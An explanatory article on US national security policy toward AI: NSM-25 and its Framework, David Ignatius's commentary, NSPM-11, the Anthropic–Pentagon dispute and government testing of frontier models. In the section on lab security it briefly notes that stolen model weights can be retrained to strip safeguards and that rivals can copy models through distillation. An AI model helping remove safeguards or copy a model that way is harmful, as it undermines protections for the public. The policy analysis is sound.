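# David Ignatius on the Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI

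## Ignatius's account of the memorandum

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden issued NSM-25, the first US national security memorandum on artificial intelligence. It directs the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other departments to use the most capable AI models within set limits, and to help protect the companies that build them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, presented it to the public. David Ignatius, who writes about foreign affairs and intelligence for The Washington Post, had known Sullivan for years and interviewed him repeatedly.

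Ignatius joined the Post in 1986, began his column in 1998 and has written 12 spy novels, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *David Ignatius*. The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *David Ignatius Has His Ear to the Ground in Washington’s Foreign Policy* (2023) describes him as known for his access to the powerful, with columns running twice a week in scores of newspapers. He was still writing for the Post in November 2026, when RealClearPolitics' *Ukraine, Russia and the Need for De-Escalation* (2026) linked to a new column by him.

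The text of Ignatius's October 2024 column on the memorandum was not available, so this account of his outlook on the subject relies on a public interview he gave five months before the memorandum and a long profile of Sullivan he published two months after it. He gives no verdict on the memorandum in either.

### The memorandum

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the departments that handle defence, intelligence and diplomacy. It binds officials but not private companies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw it. President Donald Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026, when he signed a replacement, NSPM-11 (Fudan University, 2026).

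Section 4.8 of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a memorandum on its national security aspects. The memorandum, issued a year later, is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. A further part is classified. A companion document, the Framework, covers how national security agencies may and may not use AI.

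The Biden administration released the memorandum 12 days before the presidential election. Biden was not a candidate, so most of the work of carrying it out would fall to his successor.

The memorandum's three aims are all in its very long official title. The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* quotes the White House's summary of them: the United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; the government should use cutting-edge AI for national security; and Washington should work towards international agreement on how to govern the technology. The Record itself described the purpose more bluntly, as getting more federal agencies to adopt AI to keep whatever advantage the country had over China and others. The White House (2024) attached duties to that ambition in the memorandum's opening section, including protecting human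 rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety.

Much of the memorandum concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models near the best performance available at the time. A single frontier model can summarise reports, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry, whereas engineers built earlier military and intelligence software for one job, such as picking out vehicles in aerial photographs. A model that counted as frontier AI in October 2024 stopped counting once better ones overtook it, so the policy applies to the leading companies' newest models rather than to a fixed list of products.

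### Sullivan's launch speech

Sullivan announced the memorandum on the day of its release at the National Defense University in Washington, to students of the National War College, which trains officers and civilian officials for senior posts. The White House published the speech as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024); APNSA is short for assistant to the president for national security affairs. Sullivan opened with Dwight Eisenhower, who proposed the college a few months after the Second World War and wanted it to "develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine". He asked the students to do for AI what their predecessors had done for the Cold War.

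He then set AI beside electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet, and named three ways in which it differs from them.

One was speed. Sullivan's example was protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape, which matters for designing drugs. Up to 2018, he said, scientists had established the structures of around 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of work on a single one. By 2022 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had released structures for hundreds of millions. The two figures are not quite comparable, because laboratories had measured the first set and software had predicted the second. They still support his practical point that a military or intelligence application of AI might look fundamentally different six weeks later.

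Another was uncertainty about how AI would develop. Sullivan had spent four years asking scientists, company heads and campaigners what to expect next. Some thought AI would keep improving exponentially and could transform the world within the decade. Others thought progress had levelled off or soon would, and that the important work was applying what already existed. Sullivan did not choose between these views, arguing that a national security adviser has to prepare the government for the whole range of possibilities.

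The last was ownership. Government funding and purchasing had shaped nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet. Sullivan said private companies had driven most of the past decade's progress in AI, though he granted that the Defense Department and other agencies had paid for a large share of AI research in the 20th century. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here, because the state built the bomb, owned it and decided who could know about it. In a phone call three days before he left office, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sullivan again contrasted AI with atomic weapons, space and the internet. He also said that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed.

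In October, Sullivan warned the War College that although America had the best models, a rival could still gain the lead by putting weaker ones to work sooner. He wanted agencies to use new systems just after their release, as private firms do. He also argued that safety rules would speed up adoption, as he said they had for the early railways. Shorter passages covered the theft of American AI by foreign spies and competition with China for customers abroad.

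Sullivan's launch speech was advocacy, and he gave no example of an agency that had lost ground by adopting AI too slowly or of a rival that had gained by moving faster. His claim that America might squander its lead is a forecast, and in the same speech he called the uncertainty about AI's development unprecedented.

### What Ignatius had said in May

Ignatius had spoken about much of this on 7 May 2024 at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness in Washington. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, organised the event. According to Washington AI Network's *Washington Post Columnist David Ignatius Live at the AI Expo* (2024), he was the event's first guest and the room was full. In the transcript, published as Washington AI Network's *Ep. 18*, Gaza, terrorism and the coming elections take up a good part of the half hour,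 and AI comes up mostly in connection with Ukraine.

Ignatius, who had visited Ukraine about a month earlier, called the conflict there "the first space war". He said Starlink, the satellite network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, carries the data that Ukrainian units use to communicate and coordinate. Commanders can also buy optical, thermal and radar images from several commercial satellite firms at once. AI tools then search the images and signals to identify, for example, a particular type of tank. Targeting comes next, but Ignatius said he knew little about it because most of it is secret.

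When the interviewer, Tammy Haddad, said it worried her that private industry ran so much of this, Ignatius called the arrangement a double-edged sword. Entrepreneurs had made satellite launches so cheap that a company could put thousands of satellites in orbit, but once private owners are so central to national security, "they can take their chips and walk away". As an example, he imagined Musk cutting Ukraine off because he had grown tired of the war or decided that selling cars in China mattered more. Ignatius said there was a check against that, which he did not describe, but he still found the example "all too realistic".

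His example was a satellite network, and the argument applies only partly to AI. An agency that reaches a model through the company's servers depends on that company, as Ukraine depends on the satellite operator. An agency that runs a copy on its own secure computers is less dependent, at least until the copy goes out of date, which happens quickly with frontier AI.

Sullivan saw the same dependence five months later but was calmer about it, calling it a "healthy tension" that the government was fully capable of managing. His list of things to manage included fair competition, privacy, civil rights and the safety of AI systems, but not the possibility of a supplier withdrawing. The memorandum directs agencies to look for ways to work more closely with leading AI companies and cloud computing providers, which has obvious benefits but also increases the exposure Ignatius described.

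Ignatius and Sullivan were closer on uncertainty. Ignatius said the speed at which language models learned had surprised him and even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He had asked people who design the most advanced systems whether that pace would last, and they tended to answer "I don't know". Sullivan's experts had opinions but disagreed. In either case, officials have no forecast to plan on. Ignatius concluded that people from government and industry needed to study the technology together, adding, "We better understand them before the models understand us."

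The interview says little about the subjects that take up much of the memorandum and the Framework. Ignatius did not discuss which uses of AI the government should forbid itself, or how much control a human should keep over a weapon. Asked about China, he talked about its satellites. The only misuse of AI he discussed at any length was deepfakes (fabricated images and recordings), and he spoke about them as a journalist, describing how the Post was checking material sent to it. The interview shows that he was worried about private control and about how little anyone could predict, but not whether he would have thought Biden's limits too tight or too loose.

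### The profile of Sullivan

The Post published Ignatius's profile of Sullivan, "The strategist in the hurricane", on 31 December 2024, and the TEW List newsletter reposted it as *Reviewing Biden's Foreign Policy*. Ignatius based it on interviews with Sullivan and a dozen of his close friends and advisers. It covers the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, relations with China and a Russian space weapon. It does not mention AI or the memorandum, which Sullivan had launched less than ten weeks earlier.

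Ignatius's profile of Sullivan treats technology as a matter of economics and trade policy. He credits Sullivan and an aide, Tarun Chhabra, with the thinking behind the law that subsidised American chip factories, and suggests that Sullivan's lasting achievement might turn out to be economic. He also reports the limits on technology exports to China. The profile does not mention AI or the memorandum, although Ignatius spent hours with Sullivan, who had called AI perhaps the most critical technology for national security in the years ahead. It would be wrong to read too much into the omission, since a profile covering four years and two wars leaves out a great deal.

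The profile also shows what this kind of reporting can uncover. Several of Sullivan's colleagues told Ignatius that Sullivan had offered to resign over Afghanistan. Ignatius also learned what Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said at a private meeting in Vienna in May 2023. Sullivan described the American export limits as a "small yard" with a "high fence", and Wang replied that it was a "big yard with an iron curtain". No public document would have included that exchange, but Sullivan is the source for both sides of it, and Ignatius cites no Chinese account.

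The newsletter's editor introduced Ignatius's piece as "thorough, useful, and flattering", which seems about right. Graham Allison, the Harvard professor who ranks Sullivan with Henry Kissinger, had been Sullivan's informal counsellor, as Ignatius tells the reader. Several of the most striking details come from unnamed senior officials. Ignatius gives one sentence to critics who thought Sullivan too frightened of Russian nuclear threats, without naming any of them, and gives Sullivan a paragraph to answer.

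Ignatius's account is flattering, but he makes his own judgments. He writes that Sullivan's early hopes for agreements with Russia "look naive in retrospect", and he calls the Afghan withdrawal a disaster. He describes the Ukraine policy as weakening Russia cheaply while Ukrainians did the dying, and says that Sullivan would not have put it that way. In 2016 he chided Sullivan for turning against a free-trade agreement, but he now thinks Sullivan was right. Near the end, Sullivan grades himself on five questions, including whether the administration had strengthened American technological power, and answers yes to all five. Ignatius then applies a harder test from the columnist Walter Lippmann, whether a country's promises match its strength, and finds the United States overextended.

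Access of this sort would be less useful for the AI memorandum than it was for Vienna, because most of the memorandum and all of Sullivan's speech are public, and anyone can compare them. A columnist with good sources could report arguments inside the government during the drafting, or give some hint of what the classified part covers, but readers would have to take both largely on trust. The officials who wrote the policy are poor sources on whether agencies then adopted the models, kept to the limits and got anything useful out of them, and in October 2024 they could not yet have known.

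## Using frontier AI within set limits

Sullivan argued that the Framework's clear limits should lead agencies to adopt AI sooner, though he admitted to the War College that this was a little counterintuitive. "Uncertainty breeds caution", he said. An official who doubts that a use of AI is lawful, or that the system is reliable, will usually wait. Written rules settle the first doubt, and testing settles the second.

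Officials had made the same argument to reporters the evening before. Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* quotes one as saying that without clarity on policy and law, "we are likely to see less experimentation and less adoption". The same official said that getting the most powerful systems into agencies often takes a lot of procurement work. That is a separate obstacle, which rules about proper use don't remove.

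Sullivan's comparison with the early railways supports only part of the argument. Common standards for railway equipment change what a train can physically do, but a rule about permitted uses does not change the AI model. Testing is closer to the railway case because operators can learn from it how far to trust the machine.

Sullivan later gave a broader explanation for the delays. In mid-2025 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the government was still behind in using AI, and he blamed a culture that has always been slow to adopt new technology, bureaucratic obstacles, and legal issues, particularly on classified computers. Clearer rules could fix only the legal issues. The host, Nathan Labenz, had heard that White House staff still had no chatbot at work and ran their searches at home. Sullivan agreed that this was a problem and said he had used such tools much less in office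 than he did now. The delays are weak evidence against his theory, since most of the Framework's checks had applied for only a few months.

Security vetting is a clearer case of a delay that better guidance on lawful use would not have shortened. The Pentagon's security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, for a top secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Approval for sensitive unclassified cloud systems came in June 2025, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. Better guidance also could not fund what the memorandum required, and Sullivan asked Congress at the launch to do so.

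His argument is most convincing where an agency already has an approved model and a budget, and its staff hesitate only because they are unsure whether they are allowed to use the model. Neither Sullivan nor the officials who briefed reporters said how many projects had stalled for that reason.

### What agencies had to do, and by when

The orders themselves suggest that the drafters knew unclear rules were only one of several obstacles. Much of the relevant section of the White House memorandum deals with buying, hiring and technical approval. These were the main deadlines, counted from 24 October 2024:

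| Deadline | Who had to act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (23 November 2024) | Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Set up a working group on buying AI |
| 45 days (8 December 2024) | Chief AI Officers of 11 departments and agencies | Form a group to align how agencies develop, buy, approve and evaluate AI |
| 120 days (21 February 2025) | Five departments and the intelligence agencies | Identify AI training for their staff |
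| 150 days (23 March 2025) | Defense Department | Assess whether to develop and share AI with selected allies |
| 180 days (22 April 2025) | Heads of departments using AI in national security systems | Issue or update guidance on governance and risk |
| 210 days (22 May 2025) | The working group on buying AI | Recommend changes to federal procurement rules |
| 270 days (21 July 2025) | Seven departments and other bodies | Report to the president, then yearly for at least five years |

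The working group's recommendations were supposed to speed up purchases and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. But the group could only make recommendations, and the council that writes federal procurement rules then had to consider proposing amendments. Even on schedule, any new rule was well over seven months away. Other orders had no deadline, including one to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems and one to let agencies share models and computing facilities.

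All but the first two deadlines in the table fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

### How the Framework sorted uses

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to AI in national security systems, broadly the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified work. Separate rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covered other federal uses. The Framework regulated how agencies used a model, so a model could be unrestricted in one office and forbidden in another.

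Agencies could not use AI for nine listed purposes. These included tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, and inferring a person's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight.

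The nuclear rule barred agencies from removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It covered the information that reaches the president as well as the launch order. AI could still help analyse a missile warning, as long as a person remained part of the process. The Framework did not define "critical" or specify how much time or independent information that person should have.

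Several bans added little to existing law. One barred agencies from using AI to "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech, which was already unlawful. That rule would not help an official who was unsure what the law allowed, which is a problem for Sullivan's theory.

The next category was "high-impact" use, which the Framework allowed only with required checks. It covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, among other things, national security, civil liberties or safety. Listed examples included:

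- identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist
- designing or testing sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into weapons
- using AI as the sole means of producing a finished intelligence analysis.

The line between high-impact and prohibited uses could be fine, as the last example shows. An analysis written entirely by AI was prohibited unless it carried an adequate warning to readers, in which case it was high-impact. Similarly, AI could influence an immigration decision, with checks, but could not make it.

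Uses that affected federal employees, such as hiring and promotion, had to meet the high-impact requirements and some extra ones, including notifying employees when AI had informed an adverse decision. The Framework only encouraged the same precautions for everything else. It did not list these other uses, but summarising maintenance records would probably have been one. Autonomous weapons remained under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

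An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the required checks for a particular system, after consulting the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. The officer had to find in writing that the check would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer could not delegate the power, and had to tell the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. The officer could not waive the bans on the nine prohibited purposes.

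### A watchlist model, from proposal to use

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a language model to suggest whom to put on a terrorist watchlist after reading reports, travel records and intercepted messages. The system is part of the agency's intelligence work, so the Framework applies.

The agency starts with the bans. It may not ask the model to pick out people solely because they attended a protest, or to guess their religion from photographs. The first ban probably doesn't cover a model that weighs protest attendance along with travel and contacts, because of the word "solely".

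The agency must then decide whether the use is high-impact. Classifying a person as a suspected terrorist counts as high-impact if it could affect their liberty, employment or ability to enter the country, and if the AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome. A model that ranks candidates for that label clearly meets the test, but one that only translates messages might not, even though a mistranslation could lead the agency to label someone a suspect. The agency makes this judgment itself and has a reason to play down the model's role.

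Once the agency treats the use as high-impact, it must write a risk assessment. The assessment should show that the model does the job better than the alternatives and describe how the model might fail. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use the model. The agency probably bought the model from an AI laboratory and cannot inspect the training data, so it must get a sufficient description of the data from the supplier.

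The next step is to test the model in realistic conditions. In an invented example, the agency screens a million people, of whom 100 are real threats. The model catches 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 real threats and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged is a real threat. A human reviewer could reject most of the errors, but only with enough time and independent evidence. The Framework required testing but did not set an acceptable error rate, a choice that matters here more than almost anything else in the process.

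The agency must also check whether the model performs worse for some demographic groups, which is a risk with names that have several English spellings. Where practical, a reviewer who did not help develop the system evaluates it and sends the results to the agency's AI Governance Board. Analysts need training in the model's weaknesses and in people's tendency to defer to a machine, and a named person must be accountable for each decision.

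After approval, the agency monitors the model, reviews it periodically and includes it in a yearly inventory for the national security adviser. The Chief AI Officer may waive the independent evaluation if it would delay an urgent operation.

The person on the list has little part in any of this. The requirement to notify people of adverse decisions covers only federal personnel. The Framework suggests that oversight officials ensure there is a way to handle complaints, but someone who doesn't know that a model flagged them has no reason to complain. The Framework also creates no rights enforceable in court.

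### Civil liberties objections

Watchlisting illustrates three objections on civil liberties grounds: too much happens in secret, waivers are too easy to justify, and agencies oversee themselves.

The inventory of high-impact uses went to the White House, and the Framework did not require anyone to publish it. Agencies had to publish the number of waivers in unclassified reports, but not the reasons for them. An agency could report three waivers without revealing whether they concerned translation software or a system for identifying suspects.

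A public description of a watchlist model could help people evade it. That risk justifies withholding operational details, but it is a weaker reason to withhold error rates or the general type of use. The Framework did require oversight officials to report at least once a year and to publish as much as secrecy and the law allowed.

Supporters could point out that a waiver needed a senior official's signature and an annual review, and that privacy officers had to include every waiver in reports already required by a 2007 law. Breaking Defense (2024) described the policy as an attempt to regulate sensitive uses of AI without hindering rapid progress. But an agency in a hurry can see almost any check as an unacceptable obstacle.

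The most serious weakness was probably that agencies oversaw themselves. The Chief AI Officer had to promote AI, remove barriers to its use, ensure compliance, grant waivers, and chair the governance board or choose its chair. The same officer could also serve as the "independent" evaluator of any system he or she had not been directly involved in developing. Privacy officers and whistleblower protections provided some check, but only within the executive branch.

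According to Breaking Defense, Sullivan said Biden spent two or three months going back and forth over the memorandum and wanted to know how officials could be confident of enforcement "through crisis and contingency". Under the rules, agencies had many people to report to, but no outside body had the power to stop a particular use of AI.

### What NSPM-11 changed

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which includes the Framework. The new document blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, but gives no example. It keeps much of the programme for buying and sharing models but removes most of the detailed limits on their use.

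| Subject | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying models | Working group to recommend new rules within 210 days | Agencies to update their own processes within 120 days and bring in models from several suppliers | Kept, with a shorter route |
| Shared resources | Agencies to share models and computing where appropriate | Computing plan within 90 days; data and model exchanges within 120 days | Kept and expanded |
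| Staff | Training and faster hiring | Training, special pay and a reserve of outside experts | Kept and expanded |
| Banned uses | Nine purposes, including the nuclear rule | No censorship, built-in ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | Most of the list dropped |
| High-impact uses | Required checks before and during use | No list; a new governance policy due within 90 days | Dropped, pending the new policy |
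| Testing | Realistic tests of each high-impact use | Testing of AI systems generally; standard methods within 120 days | Kept in broader terms |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officers could waive safety checks | Agency heads may keep a supplier whose contract they would otherwise have to end | New purpose |
| Responsibility | Chief AI Officers, boards and privacy officials | Commanders and heads of agencies | Specialist structure dropped |
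| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Update of the directive within 90 days, then yearly reviews | Added |
| Suppliers' control | No rule | No company may be able to disable, block or secretly alter a system in use | Added |

The unclassified text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, so a public commitment to human control over them is gone. The government may still require that control through other policies or the classified annex that NSPM-11 calls for.

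It is unclear whether officials met the 3 September 2026 deadline for the new governance policy. Under NSPM-11, the policy should match the civilian AI rules as far as appropriate. In those rules, which replaced Biden's, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to maintain strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, so the new policy could restore some of the lost protections.

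Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls NSPM-11 a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change. He makes that case in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by him and Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz is right about buying AI and about the principle that humans remain accountable. Small Wars Journal is closer to the truth on the rules of use, because a general duty to obey the law is much less specific than the watchlist procedure it replaces.

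In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable in the essay published with Horowitz's. He reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards, which is close to Sullivan's position. The two administrations disagree about which safeguards help, and neither has published adoption figures that would settle the question.

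### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Biden's rules limited what agencies could do with AI. They did not address whether a company could sell an agency a model and set its own limits on how the agency used it. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over that question in early 2026.

This account comes mainly from the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

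In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to sabotage or spying, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services.

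At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth imposed the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

The Framework would not have resolved the argument. It banned surveillance based solely on the exercise of protected rights, which is narrower than a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and it left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's own directive. Anthropic's two limits therefore addressed matters that Biden's officials had left to existing law and to the department. Amodei's point about reliability resembles the Framework's rule that an agency should not use a high-impact system that fails realistic tests, but the Framework let the agency judge the results, whereas Anthropic wanted its own judgment written into the contract.

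On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the procurement law behind the designation. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling did not give Anthropic a right to sell on its own terms.

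The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a different result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges held, two to one, that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The rulings conflict partly because they involved different statutes, but the courts also disagreed about the Constitution.

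Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a critical supplier's control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. The argument has force because a commander cannot plan around a contract dispute, but it supports changing suppliers more readily than banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

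NSPM-11, which Trump signed while both cases were under way, answers part of the question. It requires agencies to ensure that no company has the capability to disable a system or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Anthropic had no way to switch a system off, only a contractual promise from its customer. It is arguable whether such a promise counts as a "capability to prevent use", but few companies will want to test that with a government contract at stake. Nguyen and Horowitz point out that the new memorandum also leaves open whether the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what "lawful" surveillance means. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into law.

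On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The request was still pending in November.

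## Guarding AI laboratories against theft and testing their models

The memorandum also covered the companies that build AI models and what a foreign government might steal from them. Sullivan told the War College that America's competitors "would love to depose our AI leadership" and had repeatedly turned to theft and espionage.

The worry follows from his point about private ownership. An AI laboratory largely chooses its own security, unlike the builders of the atomic bomb. Its most valuable possession is a computer file containing the model weights produced by training. Training a frontier model can cost what Sullivan called staggering sums, but anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. They can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards.

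### What a rival can take

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its current capabilities, but not the knowledge of how to build the next model. The weights take up a very large file, so a laboratory has some chance of noticing when someone transfers it out of the network.

Methods, including training techniques, the choice of data and the record of failed experiments, are harder to guard because an engineer can remember much of this. They may also stay useful after the current model is out of date. Insiders can leak either weights or methods without breaking in, because they already have access. Some may be spies or under pressure from a foreign government, while others move to a competitor.

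Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, and it requires no break-in. A rival could copy an American model's skill at repairing software by opening accounts, submitting thousands of faulty programs and training its own model on the corrected versions. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but much cheaper to make. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the laboratory sells the answers. The laboratory can limit how much each customer uses or close suspicious accounts, though these measures also inconvenience honest customers. Laboratories also distil their own models to make smaller ones, so the technique itself is not improper.

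### The memorandum's orders on espionage

The White House memorandum used the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model. Weights qualified, and in some cases so did training data and code. The memorandum did not mention distillation. Its main orders were:

- By 22 January 2025, National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend how to improve the detection of foreign threats to AI companies and chip makers.
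- By 22 April 2025, the intelligence director's office, working with five departments, had to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the likeliest ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to keep reducing those risks.
- With no deadline, the committee that reviews foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, weights or similar secrets.

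Sullivan's description went further than the published orders. He said the memorandum made threats to the AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority and directed officials to give developers timely warnings. The published section on foreign spying calls for recommendations about priorities and states a general policy of helping companies "as necessary", but it sets no deadline for warnings. The classified part may contain firmer orders.

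The memorandum stated that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances. This is a judgment about intentions, and the public text cites no theft of model weights. The government may have had good reasons to keep cases secret, but readers cannot tell from the text how large the problem was.

Companies' participation was voluntary, and the memorandum did not require laboratories to meet a security standard, vet their staff or act on a warning. It also called for bringing more foreign AI experts to the United States, while listing research collaborations and insiders among the ways rivals steal. Vetting can partly reconcile recruitment and security, but slow or clumsy vetting would drive away the people the policy was meant to attract.

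Trump's replacement for the memorandum, NSPM-11, has more specific proposals. The White House gave defence, energy and intelligence officials until 3 October 2026 to form voluntary partnerships with companies to secure the companies' most advanced technology, including against "malicious distillation attacks". The government may help to vet staff, share intelligence on threats, stage mock attacks and improve security at data centres. It may also join in security research that companies cannot do alone.

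### Voluntary tests before release

An enemy can also gain a dangerous capability through an ordinary product launch. The memorandum therefore made the AI Safety Institute the laboratories' main contact for testing models before and after release. The institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other agencies handled tests that required classified information.

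| Deadline | Who had to act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days (21 February 2025) | National Security Agency (NSA) | Develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could help hackers |
| 120 days (21 February 2025) | Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 180 days (22 April 2025) | AI Safety Institute | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release, and issue guidance for developers |
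| 180 days (22 April 2025) | Energy Department | Complete initial nuclear evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it |
| 210 days (22 May 2025) | Energy and Homeland Security departments, AI Safety Institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats |
| 270 days (21 July 2025) | AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | Report findings to the president, then yearly |

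The institute's tests had to cover whether a model could help with cyber attacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. The Energy Department would test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training meant to bring out hidden abilities. Keeping nuclear tests separate makes practical sense because examiners may need secret information to know whether a model's answer is right.

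If a test revealed a serious danger, the institute could tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but it could not block the release. Even the two-model target was "subject to private sector cooperation".

That target was modest because the institute could meet it without signing up another company. It had announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, two months before the memorandum, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The memorandum sent the findings to the White House, other agencies and the developers, but did not require the institute to publish them, so outsiders cannot easily check whether agencies completed the classified work on time.

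The Trump administration kept the arrangement but renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials soon afterward told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order.

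In the essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen contrasts Biden's civilian, voluntary testing with NSPM-11, which brings testing inside the national security agencies. This contrast is a little too sharp, because Biden's memorandum already left each agency to test the models it planned to use. The institute's job was to look for dangers to the public. NSPM-11 has no direct substitute for that work, but the new executive order does, at least for hacking risks.

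### The June 2026 order and Anthropic's withdrawn models

Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose.

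NIST, the laboratories' main contact under Biden, became one of several bodies the lead agencies were to consult. The order also covered only hacking, not the biological, chemical and nuclear risks on Biden's list. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

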